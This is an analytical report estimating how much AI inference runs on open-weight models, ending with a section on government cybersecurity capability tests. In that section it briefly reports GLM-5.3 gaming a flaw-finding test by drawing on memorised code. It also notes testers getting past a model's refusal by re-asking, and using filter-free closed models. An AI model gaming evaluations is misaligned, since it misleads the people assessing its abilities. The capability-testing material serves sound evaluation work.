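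Another venture capital firm, Menlo Ventures, estimates market share from survey answers. *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (Menlo Ventures, 2026) put open-weight models at 19% of companies' AI usage, up from 11% a year earlier, but only 4% of their spending on models. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed about 400 US decision-makers for the report between 8 and 26 September. A Chinese newspaper article, *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍* (岳, 2026), adds that the usage figure refers to tokens and that the open-weight share of spending had fallen from 6%.

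The token share could rise while the spending share fell because the average price of open-weight tokens dropped by about two thirds in a year, to 13 cents per million. Closed tokens averaged about 70 cents. At those prices, 19% of tokens would account for just over 4% of spending, so Menlo's figures are consistent with one another. The previous year's shares, 11% of tokens and 6% of spending, imply that closed tokens then cost only about twice as much as open-weight ones.

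These shares are estimates based on executives' knowledge of their own companies. *2025: The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) describes the method Menlo used for the previous edition. Respondents said what share of their AI workloads used each model, and Menlo weighted the answers by the scale of each company's applications and compared the results with published financial figures. Menlo did not count tokens, so if it used the same method in 2026, an executive who misjudged the size of a coding agent's workload would have distorted the estimate. The sample is also small compared with the market. Its respondents controlled a little over $4 billion of AI spending, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), while Menlo estimates the total at $177 billion.

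The increase from 11% to 19% may also have only returned open-weight models to their 2024 position. In mid-2025, BigDATAwire reported Menlo's finding that the open-source share of company workloads had fallen from 19% to 13%, although these older figures refer to workloads and the newer ones to tokens. Menlo has invested in OpenRouter and in Anthropic, which leads Menlo's ranking with 55% of companies' spending on model access.

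Payment records don't rely on people's estimates. Econ Lab's *4 charts on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026), a newsletter from Ramp's economists, uses card and invoice payments by US businesses. In June 2026, 5.8% of businesses that paid for AI paid a platform that sells access to many models, up from 4.5% in January. Ramp treats this share as an imperfect proxy for the use of open-source and Chinese models. It can be too high because these platforms also sell closed models, or too low because it misses businesses that run downloaded models themselves.

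In Ramp's records, the platforms' median customer spent $248 per employee on AI in June, about 23 times as much as the median business that bought any AI. Of the platforms' customers, 96.4% also paid OpenAI or Anthropic. At least up to June, these businesses seem to have used cheap models alongside closed ones more often than in place of them.

### What companies say about their own use

AT&T, the US telecom company, has given the most specific figures. It runs about 40% of its AI workload on open models and aims for 70% within a year, according to the Hungarian news site Infostart, which drew on a Financial Times article. Andy Markus, its head of data and AI, said that AT&T processes 45 billion tokens a day and that cost becomes critical at that volume. The company trains open models further on its own data and says they then match or beat closed models on its tasks.

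The 40% figure for AT&T comes without a definition of workload. If it refers to tokens, open models process about 18 billion of the company's 45 billion tokens a day. If it refers to the number of applications, the token share of open models could be much higher or lower. Although AT&T is a large company, its total equals only about 0.2% of OpenRouter's daily traffic in late September. A few companies with very active agents could affect total token use more than many companies like AT&T.

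Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that Revolut, a London-based financial technology company, moved 2,000 engineers from Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models and says its coding costs fell by 90%. The report covers only coding, so it doesn't show what share of the company's total AI inference runs on open-weight models. The saving is plausible. If the engineers used as many tokens as before, the new models would have to cost a tenth as much per token, and coding agents on Vercel's gateway paid less than a tenth as much for DeepSeek's models as for Anthropic's.

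The finance chief of SAP, the German business software company, said in October that SAP was replacing some of its costliest models with cheaper ones where performance held up, according to Marchandon. Cybernews adds that the replacements were open-weight models and that the changes covered SAP products, including an assistant for its own consultants. SAP gave no percentage, and without knowing how much of its traffic the old models carried, outsiders cannot tell whether the change was large.

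Digital Realty, a data centre operator, built an internal chat service on open-weight models and keeps customer data out of closed ones because it wants control over data. This is also a common motive in surveys. The company still chooses between open and closed models according to how sensitive and difficult each task is.

According to @IT's description of a Mozilla study, the payments company Stripe runs open models on its own hardware and handles 50 million requests a day. Stripe cut its inference costs by 73% and needs only a third as many graphics processors to run the models. Because the comparison is with the number of processors it used before, Stripe was probably hosting models already and saved money by running them more efficiently. The case is therefore weak evidence of a move away from closed models, but it shows that one company can make tens of millions of requests a day that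 no gateway records.

High bills do not always lead companies to open-weight models. Uber used up its 2026 budget for AI coding in four months, then capped each employee's spending at $1,500 a month per tool. Other companies can ask a closed developer for a discount, and announcing that they are trying Chinese models may help them get one. Public cases are also self-selected, since a company that tried an open model and went back to a closed one has little reason to say so.

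Mentions of open-weight or open-source models in earnings reports and at investor conferences in August and September were six times as frequent as a year earlier, according to data from the research platform AlphaSense cited by Infostart. Anthropic warned in the prospectus for its stock market listing that customers might move to cheaper options, including open-weight models. The warning shows that Anthropic takes the threat seriously, but prospectuses list many possible risks, so it is not evidence that customers have left.

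### Downloads and derivatives

Download counts include some of the self-hosted use that payment records miss. Lambert and Brand track about 1,500 open language models on Hugging Face and leave out other types, such as image generators. By March 2026, downloads, including automated ones, had reached 1.15 billion for the Chinese models, 723 million for the American ones and 163 million for the European ones. Alibaba's Qwen family had 942 million downloads, almost twice as many as Meta's Llama.

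Lambert and Brand changed their method shortly before the Chinese lead grew. For the period up to 10 July 2025, they used historical figures from Hugging Face and removed daily spikes. From August 2025, they added their own daily readings without removing spikes. The Chinese total passed the American one in late July 2025, and its lead grew from 23 million to 428 million by March 2026. Spikes in the unfiltered data may account for part of that growth. But other records, including OpenRouter's traffic, show the same shift towards Chinese models, so the change in method cannot explain all of the growth.

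Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three quarters of downloads, because they run on cheap hardware and load quickly. They are also the usual choice for automated tests. When a developer introduces a new model design, engineers often use its smallest version to test whether their software works with the whole family. Pythia-160M, a tiny model that researchers built to study how language models learn, had 13.4 million downloads by May 2026. DeepSeek V3, which is thousands of times larger and far more capable, had 16.5 million. Few products could have much use for Pythia-160M, so programs probably account for most of its downloads.

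To compare models more fairly, Lambert and Brand devised the Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM. They sort models into seven size classes and record each model's total downloads at fixed ages, from 7 to 365 days after release. The score is

RAM = *D* / *C*

where *D* is the model's total downloads at a given age, and *C* is the total that the tenth most downloaded model in the same size class had at the same age. They use the tenth model because one runaway success can raise an average roughly tenfold. A score above 1 means that the model is ahead of the tenth-placed model's pace.

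For example, Qwen3.5-4B had about 2.4 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth-highest count in its size class at that age was 500,000, so it scored 4.8. OpenAI's much larger GPT-OSS 120B scored 20.3 after 180 days, so its downloads were more exceptional for its size. DeepSeek V3.2 scored below 1 throughout, even though DeepSeek was among the most-used developers on OpenRouter in the same months.

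RAM corrects for size and time since release, but it does not remove automated downloads, which cancel out only if a model attracts about as many as others in its class. The correction for age is also incomplete because Hugging Face has grown. A model released in 2026 has more potential downloaders in its first month than one released in 2023, and some of the thresholds come from older models. Lambert and Brand update the thresholds every quarter, which should help. RAM also cannot give a share of total use, because each score compares a model with its own class.

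Derivatives are models made by training an existing model further. Lambert and Brand count those with more than five downloads whose uploaders name the original model on Hugging Face. They exclude copies that were only converted to run on personal computers. Qwen's share of new derivatives rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026, while Llama's fell from a peak of 44% to 11%.

These counts include only derivatives that people publish. Companies rarely publish the models they train on their own data, so AT&T's, for example, are counted only if it uploads them. Such training is also uncommon. According to 观察者网, Menlo found that 10% of AI developers used it in 2026, up from 6% a year earlier, and that 91% of them relied on outside partners. Derivatives are therefore better evidence about researchers and hobbyists than about products.

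### Which models scientists use

Scientific papers usually name the models their authors used, whether the authors bought access or ran a downloaded copy. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026) searched 21 million full-text articles for model names. Software then checked that a word such as "Llama" or "Gemini" referred to the language model and that the authors had used the model for more than polishing their prose. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026.

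Papers that used a single model family give the clearest results, because their authors had to choose one. Open-weight families accounted for 44.0% of these papers in the first half of 2026. The share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 80.9% in 2023 to 44.2%, and Qwen alone reached 22.0%. Among papers that used several families, 87.2% included an open-weight one, but many of these papers compare models, so including a model is not a sign of preference.

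Researchers at Chinese institutions wrote about a quarter of the 2026 papers and accounted for 44% of the growth in open-weight use since 2023. They had 2.23 times the odds of choosing an open-weight model, after adjusting for field and date. The difference comes from their greater use of Chinese models. Dunivin estimates that 37.1% of papers from Chinese institutions used a Chinese open-weight family, compared with 9.2% of papers with no visible link to China. The papers with no visible link were slightly more likely to use other open-weight models.

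The software makes mistakes. When it classified passages as using a model or only mentioning it, it agreed with the reference labels 89% of the time. Most of those labels came from a DeepSeek model, which Dunivin had first checked against 150 hand-labelled passages. Dunivin also classifies whole model families as open or closed, so the open-weight share may be slightly too high because Alibaba keeps some Qwen models closed. Papers appear months after researchers choose a model, so the 2026 figures partly reflect choices made in 2025. Running an experiment is also very different from serving customers every day, and researchers value being able to keep an exact copy of a model more than most businesses do.

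### Why the measures disagree

The same four open-weight families rank in opposite orders depending on the measure. The spending figures are Menlo's estimates for US companies.

| Model family | Downloads by early 2026 | Share of single-family papers, January to June 2026 | Share of US companies' open-weight spending, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 942 million | 22.0% | 3% |
| Llama | 476 million | 8.6% | 7% |
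| DeepSeek | 128 million | 3.0% | 15% |
| Kimi | 12 million for Kimi K2.5 alone | 0.1% | 61% |

Size and price explain much of the reversal. Many Qwen models are small enough to run on one machine, so researchers and engineers download them and pay Alibaba nothing. The large Kimi models need hardware that few organisations own, so most users pay by the token, at higher prices than DeepSeek charges, and these payments appear in spending estimates. Download counts can understate the use of such models. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash came out in December 2025 and had 27.2% of the tokens among OpenRouter's leading open models by January, but Lambert and Brand found no comparable rise in its downloads.

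Lambert and Brand argue that their usage data correlate strongly with downloads. That holds for countries, since Chinese models overtook American ones on several measures within a few months, but not for some model families. Llama's share of tokens among OpenRouter's leading open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August, but Llama still has the second-highest download total.

Gateways and company surveys report different open-weight shares mainly because they cover different customers. Menlo's 19% includes companies that buy directly from closed developers. Menlo's estimate of 2,900 trillion open-weight tokens a month, which 观察者网 reports, is nearly seven times OpenRouter's open-weight traffic in the autumn. Open-weight models can therefore have both a 19% share of companies' tokens and a majority on OpenRouter.

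Survey questions also measure different things, so their results can differ and still all be accurate. A bank that sorts its email with a small Qwen model and uses Claude for everything else has adopted open models by McKinsey's definition. Its chief information officer might tell Andreessen Horowitz that the bank prefers closed models, and tell Capgemini that it expects to use open-weight ones more. The email sorter would barely show up in Menlo's figures.

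Surveys, like usage records, miss open-weight models inside closed products. Cursor, a US company that sells an AI coding tool, built one of its models by further training a Chinese open-weight model. An executive whose engineers use that model would probably name Cursor in a survey.

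## Estimating the share of all AI inference

No organisation can observe all of the world's AI inference. Gateways such as OpenRouter and Vercel miss self-hosted models and everything people type into ChatGPT or Google Search. They also handle few requests from people in China, most of whom use domestic services. Estimating a world total therefore requires combining the figures that large providers choose to publish with assumptions about the rest.

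### What the large providers publish

Google's parent company, Alphabet, told investors in May 2026 that Google was processing 3.2 quadrillion (3,200 trillion) tokens a month "across our surfaces", or about 107 trillion a day. Google's APIs, through which other companies' software sends requests to its models, processed about 19 billion tokens a minute, or 27 trillion a day. Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026) describes the API figure as "direct API use by our customers". If the larger figure includes the smaller one, about three quarters of Google's tokens come from its own products. API use had reached nearly 32 billion tokens a minute by late October, more than four times the level of a year earlier, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026).

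OpenAI publishes only part of its volume. In *The next phase of enterprise AI* (spring 2026), its chief revenue officer, Dresser, put its API traffic at more than 15 billion tokens a minute, or about 22 trillion a day. She gave no figure for ChatGPT, which 1.2 billion people were using every week by September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026).

Anthropic's total is also unknown. The one hint in Thompson's (2026) tally of providers' volumes is that Meta's staff used 60.2 trillion Claude tokens in 30 days, about 2 trillion a day. That is more than 40 times AT&T's daily volume on all its models.

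The only Microsoft figure is old. Tunguz (2025) quotes the company as saying that Foundry, its service for building on AI models, processed 50 trillion tokens in one month in early 2025, or about 1.7 trillion a day.

Among Chinese companies, TikTok's owner ByteDance publishes the largest token count. Its Doubao models were processing 180 trillion tokens a day in June 2026, more than ten times as many as a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *豆包大模型的日均tokens调用量达到180万亿* (2026). Alibaba gave no token total in the prepared remarks of its November results call, but said its AI products were earning more than $10 billion a year, according to the transcript in 中财网's *阿里巴巴电话会：正使用自研芯片训练下一代新模型* (2026).

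世界新聞網's *AI推理需求爆發 中企搶建Token工廠 火山引擎市占奪冠* (2026) reports that IDC, a market research firm, counted 1,944 trillion tokens on Chinese public clouds in 2025. Alibaba had 28% of them, or about 1.5 trillion a day, but that figure is badly out of date. In November 2026 a livestreamer and an Alibaba vice president sold memberships worth about 2 trillion tokens in half an hour.

| Provider | Date | Trillion tokens a day | What the figure covers |
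|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | June 2026 | 180 | All use of the Doubao models |
| Google | May 2026 | 107 | All products |
| Google | October 2026 | 46 | API use of Google's own models |
| OpenAI | Spring 2026 | 22 | API only, without ChatGPT |
| Microsoft | Early 2025 | 1.7 | Foundry only |
| Alibaba | Average for 2025 | 1.5 | Public cloud only, IDC's estimate |
| OpenRouter | 23–29 November 2026 | 36 | All requests through the gateway |

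*【ＡＩ】中國AI大模型周調用量環比增近50%，DeepSeek單款模型達100萬億Token創新高* (經濟通, 2026) reports that OpenRouter processed 252 trillion tokens in one week, 100 trillion of them on a single DeepSeek model. At that pace, OpenRouter would process about 1.1 quadrillion tokens a month, a third of Google's total for May. But the two figures are six months apart, and Google's volume has grown since.

The figure for Google's API is closer in date to OpenRouter's. Google's API handled about 46 trillion tokens a day in late October, while OpenRouter handled about 23 trillion a day in late September and 36 trillion in late November. OpenRouter therefore carried roughly half to four fifths as much traffic as Google's API. OpenRouter sells a lot of inference but accounts for a small part of the world total, because most tokens never pass through an API.

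### How many tokens China uses

Chinese institutes have published daily totals for the whole country, but the totals conflict. Global Times' *China's token prices double, usage triples amid AI application boom* (2026) reports that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology put use in June 2026 at about 500 trillion tokens a day, nearly four times the level of December 2025, which would have been a little over 125 trillion. Global Times' *China's daily AI token use surges to 140 trillion* (2026) reports a government monitoring figure of 140 trillion for March. If both reports are right, use hardly grew in the first quarter and then more than tripled in the second. Agents could have caused such a jump, but so could a broader definition of what to count.

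Another state institute, CCID, gave a much lower number for June, just over 175 trillion a day, according to IT之家's *工信部赛迪研究院：我国人工智能推理数据量首超训练数据量* (2026). This fits the March figure better, but it is less than ByteDance reported for its own models in June, so it must leave out something large.

IDC's count is even smaller. 金融界's *中国MaaS市场2026年上半年规模106.3亿元，同比增长889.4%* (2026) reports 2,858 trillion tokens for the first half of 2026, about 16 trillion a day. China would use that many tokens in less than six days at the academy's June rate. IDC measures the market in which companies sell access to models, but the academy's figure probably also includes the tokens that ByteDance, Tencent and others use inside their own apps.

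ByteDance's market share gives a rough check on the national total. Its cloud business handled 49.5% of the tokens on Chinese public clouds in 2025. If Doubao's 180 trillion tokens were the same share of all Chinese use, the national total in June would have been about 364 trillion. The estimate below uses 500 trillion, which Chinese state television still gave as the latest figure in November, according to 第一财经's *我国日均词元调用量已突破500万亿* (2026). It then tests 364 trillion as an alternative.

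### A weighted estimate for June 2026

June 2026 is the best month to estimate, because the Chinese figures date from then and Google's total from a month earlier. The method divides the world's inference into channels according to who runs the model. If *w* is a channel's share of all tokens and *o* is the open-weight share within that channel, then

open-weight share of all inference = the sum of *w* × *o* over all channels.

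A channel that processes 30% of the world's tokens, 40% of them on open-weight models, adds 12 percentage points to the open-weight share of all inference. Counting gateways as a separate channel would count the same tokens twice, because gateways pass each request to a developer or host that is already included.

Each cell in the table gives trillions of tokens a day, followed by the assumed open-weight share.

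| Channel | Low case | Middle case | High case | Source of the volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, all products and APIs | 107, 0% | 107, 0% | 107, 0% | Published |
| OpenAI's API | 22, 0% | 22, 0% | 22, 0% | Published |
| Closed models that Anthropic, Microsoft and others sell to businesses | 400, 0% | 250, 0% | 100, 0% | Assumed |
| ChatGPT and other chat products outside China | 100, 0% | 100, 0% | 100, 0% | Assumed |
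| ByteDance's Doubao models | 180, 0% | 180, 0% | 180, 0% | Published |
| The rest of China | 320, 15% | 320, 40% | 320, 70% | Official count minus ByteDance |
| Open-weight models on independent hosts or users' own machines outside China | 20, 100% | 60, 100% | 150, 100% | Assumed |
| **All tokens** | 1,149 | 1,039 | 979 | |
| **Open-weight tokens** | 68 | 188 | 374 | |
| **Open-weight share** | 6% | 18% | 38% | |

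In the middle case, the rest of China accounts for 31% of the world's tokens and adds about 12 percentage points to the open-weight share. Hosting providers and self-hosting outside China add about 6.

The figure of 250 trillion tokens a day for closed models sold to businesses comes from Menlo Ventures' survey estimates. Menlo estimates 2,900 trillion open-weight tokens a month, or 19% of company use, which implies about 410 trillion closed tokens a day in September. Google's API traffic was growing by about 40% a quarter, and removing one quarter of growth at that rate gives about 290 trillion for June. Subtracting Google's and OpenAI's API tokens leaves roughly 250 trillion. The same growth adjustment gives about 70 trillion open-weight tokens a day. Some of those went to the Chinese developers' own services, which belong in the row for China, so the middle case uses 60 trillion.

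The 100 trillion for chat products is a guess. Thompson cites comments from OpenAI in late 2025 that suggest it was generating about 10 trillion tokens a day. At Thompson's assumed ratio of three input tokens for every output token, OpenAI's total would be about 40 trillion a day. OpenAI has grown since then, and the row also covers its competitors.

The zeros for Google and ByteDance are simplifications. Google's total may include some use of its open-weight Gemma models. Tunguz assumed 5% for this, which would add half a percentage point to the middle case. ByteDance keeps the weights of its main Doubao models private.

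The 40% estimate for the rest of China has the least evidence behind it. According to IDC's 2025 figures, Alibaba served 28% of public cloud tokens, Baidu 10% and smaller providers 12.5%, while ByteDance served the rest. If half of Alibaba's tokens and half of the smaller providers' tokens ran on models with published weights, and none of Baidu's did, the open-weight share outside ByteDance would be 40%. Alibaba does not say how its traffic divides between its open-weight and closed Qwen models.

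Newer data point to a higher number. 华尔街见闻's *IDC：阿里云占中国大语言模型MaaS市场份额46.6%，位居第一* (2026) puts Alibaba at 46.6% of China's language-model service market in the first half of 2026, Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai and the GLM models) at 10.6% and ByteDance at 10.2%. If half of Alibaba's share, all of Zhipu's and half of the remainder are open-weight, then open-weight models have about 56% of the market outside ByteDance, which would raise the world figure from 18% to 23%. However, these are shares of revenue, and a cheap model can process many tokens while earning little revenue.

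Independent Chinese hosts are also sizeable. PPIO, which sells access to models, processed 3.4 trillion tokens a day in September. The academy monitors DeepSeek, Qwen, GLM and Kimi models on third-party platforms, and IT之家's *中国信通院：6 月国内词元日均消耗量约 500 万亿* (2026) reports that some of these platforms run the models much better than their developers do. The open-weight share of tokens inside Chinese companies' own apps could be higher or lower, and those tokens probably make up most of the 320 trillion.

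Changing one assumption at a time, with the rest of the middle case fixed, shows which matters most.

| Assumption | Change | Open-weight share of all inference |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight share in the rest of China | 15% to 70% | 10% to 27% |
| Open-weight tokens on independent hosts or users' own machines outside China | 20 to 150 trillion a day | 15% to 25% |
| Closed tokens that Anthropic, Microsoft and others sell to businesses | 400 to 100 trillion a day | 16% to 21% |
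| China's national total | 364 trillion a day instead of 500 | 15% |

The estimate depends most on the open-weight share of Chinese inference outside ByteDance, which nobody has published. If CCID's figure of 175 trillion were right, ByteDance would account for all Chinese use and the estimated open-weight share worldwide would fall to about 8%.

Self-hosting is hard to estimate because a few users can change the total. AT&T runs about 18 billion tokens a day on open models if its 40% figure refers to tokens. Reaching 60 trillion a day would take more than 3,000 companies with that usage. But Thompson lists a single OpenAI employee who used 603 billion tokens in 30 days, or about 20 billion a day. A few thousand people running agents that heavily on their own servers would account for all 60 trillion without appearing in any public record.

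The estimated total of 1,039 trillion tokens a day may also be too high. Thompson's figures for the end of 2025 suggest about 240 trillion a day worldwide, counting both input and output, so the total would have had to more than quadruple in six months. Google's daily volume grew only about two and a half times between October 2025 and May 2026. The Chinese count accounts for a little under half of the increase, and most of the rest comes from the rows with assumed volumes.

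The share has probably risen since June, but perhaps not by much. If open-weight use on hosts and private machines outside China doubled by autumn while every other channel grew by 40%, the middle case would rise from 18% to 20%.

### Whether search and chat products count as production

Google Search and ChatGPT have very large numbers of users, and their inference is production use, so it belongs in any estimate of the share of the world's AI inference that runs on open-weight models. But their users don't choose the model. Google will run Gemini in Search whatever DeepSeek charges, and its AI summaries appear whether or not the person searching asked for one. An estimate of which models organisations choose, and which ones their security staff will have to protect, should leave these products out.

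The narrower calculation includes only Google's and OpenAI's API traffic, the closed models that other companies sell to businesses, the Chinese model services that IDC counts, and the hosts and self-hosting outside China. In the middle case, these channels process about 375 trillion tokens a day, and the open-weight share is about 17%. The share barely changes because the narrower definition also excludes most Chinese open-weight tokens, which come from companies' own apps.

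Without the big consumer products, the range widens to about 4% in the low case and 49% in the high one. The result then depends mainly on two unknown volumes: open-weight use on hosts and private machines, and business use of closed models sold by Anthropic, Microsoft and others. IDC's count omits Chinese companies that host their own models, so the true share may be somewhat higher.

### Two public claims

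In September 2025 Tunguz estimated that open-source models carried "around 1-3% of total inference". In a footnote, Tunguz put daily volume at 33 trillion tokens each for Google and Microsoft's Azure, about 2 trillion each for six specialist hosts, and 5 trillion each for OpenAI and Anthropic, for a total of 88 trillion. Tunguz then assumed that 5% of Google's tokens came from open models, which is 1.65 trillion, or 1.9% of the total.

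This leaves out the hosts. One of the six, Together AI, had just reported 2 trillion tokens a day of open-source inference, and the others sell much the same service. If all 12 trillion are open-weight, the share rises to between 15% and 16%. The Azure figure also looks too high. Microsoft published a figure of 50 trillion tokens a month, which is 1.7 trillion a day. Tunguz's table treats 1.7 trillion as the monthly total, which makes its daily figure 30 times too small. With Azure at 1.7 trillion a day, the share would be about 24%. The share falls within the 1–3% range only if Together was the only sizeable host and almost none of Google's tokens came from Gemma.

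Tunguz called the OpenAI and Anthropic numbers "estimates from thin air" and the whole calculation very rough. The calculation also omitted China. If the academy's figures are right, China was using more tokens by December than the 88 trillion Tunguz gave for the whole world. The 1–3% estimate was almost certainly too low for September 2025.

In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, published on 31 July, Mozilla's chief technology officer, Krikorian (2026), made the much larger claim that open models "do about a third of the world's AI work" for about 4% of the money. The one-third figure matches open models' share of tokens on OpenRouter in late 2025.

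Open-weight models could process a third of the world's tokens, but only under unlikely assumptions. With everything else at the middle case, either about 90% of the tokens in the rest of China would have to be open-weight, or hosts and self-hosters outside China would have to process nearly 300 trillion tokens a day, five times the middle assumption. The share also reaches a third if both are at their high values, 70% and 150 trillion.

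The two halves of Krikorian's claim are also hard to reconcile. If open-weight models had a third of the tokens and 4% of the spending, a closed token would cost 12 times as much as an open-weight one. The ratio was about 10 on Vercel's gateway in June, about 4 on OpenRouter in the autumn and a little over 5 in Menlo's estimates for September. At Menlo's ratio, 4% of the spending corresponds to about 18% of the tokens. That matches the middle case, but this is weak support because both numbers rely on Menlo's data.

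Leaving out search and chat products does not make the claim plausible, because hosts and self-hosters outside China would still need to process about 150 trillion tokens a day for it to be true. For mid-2026, "about a fifth" fits the evidence better than "about a third", though both are estimates.

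## Tests of open-weight models on cybersecurity tasks

The danger from attackers depends more on what the best open-weight models can do than on how many tokens open-weight models process. Two government bodies publish detailed tests of these capabilities: the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology. Epoch AI, a non-profit research group, publishes similar comparisons. In the second half of 2026, most of their estimates put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones on hacking tasks.

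### What the tests measure

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag exercise. Its designer builds a small program or website with a deliberate weakness and hides a piece of text, the flag, behind it. A model that returns the flag has almost certainly got past the weakness, so a computer can mark the answer. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) used 285 difficult exercises from a training platform that Arizona State University developed. AISI has its own set of short tasks, which it grades by the security experience a person would need, from almost none to more than ten years. These exercises don't test the search for a target, because the model is given a small amount of code and told that it contains a weakness.

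Other benchmarks use known flaws in real software. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, includes 41 flaws from V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixed it, then tries to write the most powerful exploit it can, meaning code that takes advantage of the flaw. CAISI scores 16 milestones, from reaching the faulty code to running any program the attacker chooses on the target, and reports the percentage reached across all the flaws. A model can score well without completing an attack. Because the patch shows where the flaw is, a model that does well on ExploitBench could still be poor at finding flaws.

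*GLM-5.3* (2026), by the Italian IT company noze, makes a similar point about CyberGym, another popular benchmark. It notes that the paper introducing CyberGym reported 759 crashes in real software, and that manual checking of them confirmed nine previously unknown flaws, or about one for every 84 crashes.

Memorised code can also raise scores. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August 2026, to find them. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original program can identify the changed lines. This does not help it find an undiscovered flaw, because the memorised version contains the flaw too. Irregular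 saw the same behaviour in closed models, so the problem affects both open and closed models, though perhaps not equally.

A cyber range is a simulated network on which a model must carry out a whole attack. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and an attack path of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. AISI runs each model ten times with a limit of 100 million tokens and reports the average number of steps completed. The range has no defenders or defensive software, and there is no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. The designers also made sure that a route through the range exists.

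Zero Energy, a newer AISI range, has stronger protections and no planted route. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra's median run at 15.4 hours, 73.1 million tokens and $168. Nobody was responding to the intrusion, AISI had turned off one important Windows protection for technical reasons, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. AISI has reported Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's closed models, so the results show progress among leading closed models but do not yet help to measure the gap between closed and open-weight models.

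### Open-weight and closed models on the same tests

CAISI's July 2026 assessment compared GLM-5.2 with three closed models, including Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available in April only to selected defenders.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capture-the-flag exercises | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

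CAISI allowed 300 messages for each ExploitBench task and a million weighted tokens for each capture-the-flag exercise. Output counts in full, new input counts at 23%, and all input, including resent history, counts at a further 2%. An agent that wrote 200,000 tokens and read a million new ones, with 20 million tokens of input in total, would use 830,000 weighted tokens. The low weight on resent history keeps an agent from exhausting its budget just by rereading it.

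CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. For the closed models, it used versions without the filters that normally block dangerous requests, so the scores compare the models' capabilities rather than what the public can get from them. Refusals barely affected the open-weight results. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious questions in a separate CAISI test but never refused to develop an exploit as an agent. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's short tasks, and AISI got past this by asking again.

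*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gave Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 32% on ExploitBench in July, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%. However, Kimi K3 did not produce a complete exploit for any of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models averaged 20. On The Last Ones, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best closed models. The assessment's 24% for GLM-5.2 exceeds the 21.4% in CAISI's own report by well over CAISI's standard error of 0.9 points. The test set-ups probably differed, so a gap of two or three points between models run by different testers means little.

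Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten attempts. The two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven of their ten. One success in ten attempts is consistent with a true success rate from under 1% to over 40%, so the result shows that Kimi K3 can finish the range but gives little information about how often it would.

Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, reported that GLM-5.3 shares Mythos Preview's ability to build complete exploits without human help. According to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a harder internal Anthropic benchmark, GLM-5.3 gained control of the target program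 in 4 of 100 tasks, while GLM-5.2 failed all of them.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and argues for controlled release, so it has a reason to stress the dangers of GLM-5.3. But government tests have also raised concerns. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Japan's AI Safety Institute found in October that the model's ability to write attack code was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026).

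Open-weight models do worse when the task is long. GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* also reports that GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten scenarios in a separate test that was not identical. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 kept track of long attacks better than GLM-5.2, which had solved none of the same scenarios, but that Kimi K3 had no confirmed successes on a harder set.

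A November test by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, found a smaller gap between open-weight and closed models. the-geek.ru's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* reports that DeepSeek's open-weight model completed an average of 73% of the tasks across two tests, compared with 81% for Daybreak, a cybersecurity model that OpenAI offers only to trusted partners. The models attacked imitation company networks by following multi-stage instructions, which may have removed much of the planning that makes long attacks hard. An attack cost $2 to $3 in tokens with DeepSeek, and $17 to $46 with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol.

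### How testers calculate the lag

The usual way to measure an open-weight model's lag behind closed models is to find the first closed model that did as well and count the months between their releases. GLM-5.2 scored about the same as Claude Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 and GLM-5.2 in June, so the lag was four months.

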